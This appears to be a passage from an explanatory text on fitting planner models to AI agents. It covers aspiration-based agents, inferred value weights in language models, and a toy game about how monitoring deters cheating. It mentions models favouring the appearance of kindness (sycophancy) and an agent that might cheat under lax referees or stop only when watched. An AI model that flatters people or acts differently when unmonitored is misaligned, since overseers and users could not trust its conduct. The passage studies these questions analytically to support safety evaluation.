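Another version trained separate networks for the upper and lower limits. After 100,000 steps, these networks chose the right actions in a boat race and a bandit game but still underestimated their values. After a million steps, the version with the guaranteed rule had caught up with the simpler one. Both did poorly on an empty grid, possibly because the two networks had learned from visits to different parts of it.

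The rule for mixing actions carried over to deep learning, but its guarantee depends on accurate ranges, and the networks' ranges were often inaccurate. By the time of *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, SatisfIA had switched from learning to planning, on the working hypothesis that the decision algorithm must be hard-coded and kept separate from the model of the world. This rules out a single large network trained to choose actions, so the project's later results don't describe such networks.

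The word "aspiration" can also mean a target that determines how much an agent explores. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) uses such a target in a deep RL agent, which matched or exceeded the returns of standard methods. That is a success for efficient learning, but a SatisfIA agent is meant to meet its target, so exceeding it would be a failure.

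### Fitting a planner to a language model

Researchers can also leave the trained agent unchanged and fit an explicit model to its choices, as they do with people. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Stan program based on an existing cognitive model of polite speech. In the model, a speaker has to describe, say, a friend's cake that deserves one star out of five. The speaker makes a softmax choice among eight phrases, such as "amazing" or "not amazing", weighing being informative, making the friend feel good, and appearing to care about one or the other.

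Murthy and colleagues inferred these weights for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On new data, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights, which are a weak baseline. When told to make people feel good, the models put a lot of weight on appearing kind and little on informing the friend or actually being kind. The researchers had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, but haven't yet tested models trained to be sycophantic.

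The researchers kept the form of the human model, but they had to prompt each language model to judge which phrases were true of each rating. They acknowledge that the goals that explain people's speech may not best describe a language model.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fitted a planner to three open models of about 30 billion parameters: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. Each played three games with a scripted partner, choosing a number from 0 to 10 in each round. The utility function has weights for the player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The choice rule is

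```
P(action) = (1 - lapse) * ((1 - short) * pFull + short * pOne)
            + lapse / 11
```

`pFull` is the softmax probability when the model plans to the end of the game, and `pOne` is the probability when it looks only one step ahead. The planner can also discount later rewards and favour repeating its last choice. During a lapse, the model picks any of the 11 actions at random, whatever is at stake, so it can make disastrous mistakes that are almost impossible under softmax.

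Suppose that each token a player contributes in one of the games returns 0.6 to the player and gives 0.8 to the partner, so the player loses 0.4. If only the two payoffs matter, the player should contribute when the partner's payoff gets more than a third of the weight. In separate questionnaire-style tasks, all three language models weighed the two payoffs about equally, which implies contributing, but the inferred weight on the partner in the games was close to zero. Someone who set `utility` from the questionnaires would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

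Instructions about what to value had a clear effect, but its size depended on the game. When the models were told to care only about the environment, their average inferred environmental weight was 0.985 in a game about avoiding a shared loss but only 0.423 in a game about using up a shared resource. Still, a planner fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as an optimal planner that was given the intended preferences.

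A utility function with softmax choice and limited planning thus had predictive value, but one set of weights did not describe the agent everywhere. Abels and colleagues also say that their method can't uniquely separate preferences from decision errors. Their games were short, and the partners' rules were available to the models.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that the assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning are unlikely to hold for language model agents. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined gpt-oss-20b as it fetched a key, opened a door and walked to a goal on a 9 × 9 map. They fitted a softmax model that values each move by the state it leads to. The softmax model predicted 45% of held-out moves when the language model had reasoned first and 29%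 when it hadn't, compared with 25% for guessing. The same method recovered an optimal planner's moves much better, so the method alone doesn't explain the poor fit.

Okcu and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read the agent's position and other facts from the network's internal activity. After the model reasoned, its actions fitted these decoded beliefs better, although the beliefs became less precise. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway. An agent program can make that mistake only through noise, because `act` uses `belief` directly.

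Adding a sentence that called the model's second choice correct changed its preferred move in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. A targeted edit to its internal activity produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random edit of the same size. Other edits might work better, but researchers who can read information from part of a network can't assume that editing that part will change the agent's behaviour, as editing a line of code could. Dividing the agent into belief, preference and decision still helps researchers ask what went wrong, as long as they measure the connections between the three.

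### Six questions to ask of a small model

In the red-light game, a penalty of 0.5 for running a red light deters the player only if the referee catches at least half of all violations. Someone might cite this result when deciding how closely to monitor a trained agent.

1. *Is the result a counterexample, a proof or a number?* It refutes the claim that the charge always deters cheating. The 50% is only a number, and it comes from a prize of 1 and a charge of 0.5. With a charge of 0.2, the threshold would be 80%.
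2. *Does it depend on the decision rule?* Yes. When the referee catches 70% of cheats, running the light is worth −0.2, so a maximiser always stops. A softmax player with alpha at 1 still runs the light 45% of the time, and for that player there is no sharp threshold at all.
3. *What in the trained agent corresponds to each line of the program?* The charge would be part of the training reward, which shapes the network but isn't stored in it as a line of code. The program's player also knows the detection rate, while a network has only its experience in training. If it trained with a strict referee, it might keep stopping out of habit under a lax one, so the program could overstate the danger as well as understate it.
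4. *What did the author leave out?* The player can't interfere with the referee, and can't have learned to stop only when someone is watching.
5. *What test on a trained agent could prove the prediction wrong?* Researchers could train networks at several detection rates, move each network to the other rates, and continue training. If cheating didn't increase as detection fell, the small model would be a poor guide to these networks.
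6. *What decision can the result support?* It is a good reason to reject a safety argument that relies on the charge without measuring the detection rate. It isn't a reason to treat a detection rate of 51% as safe.
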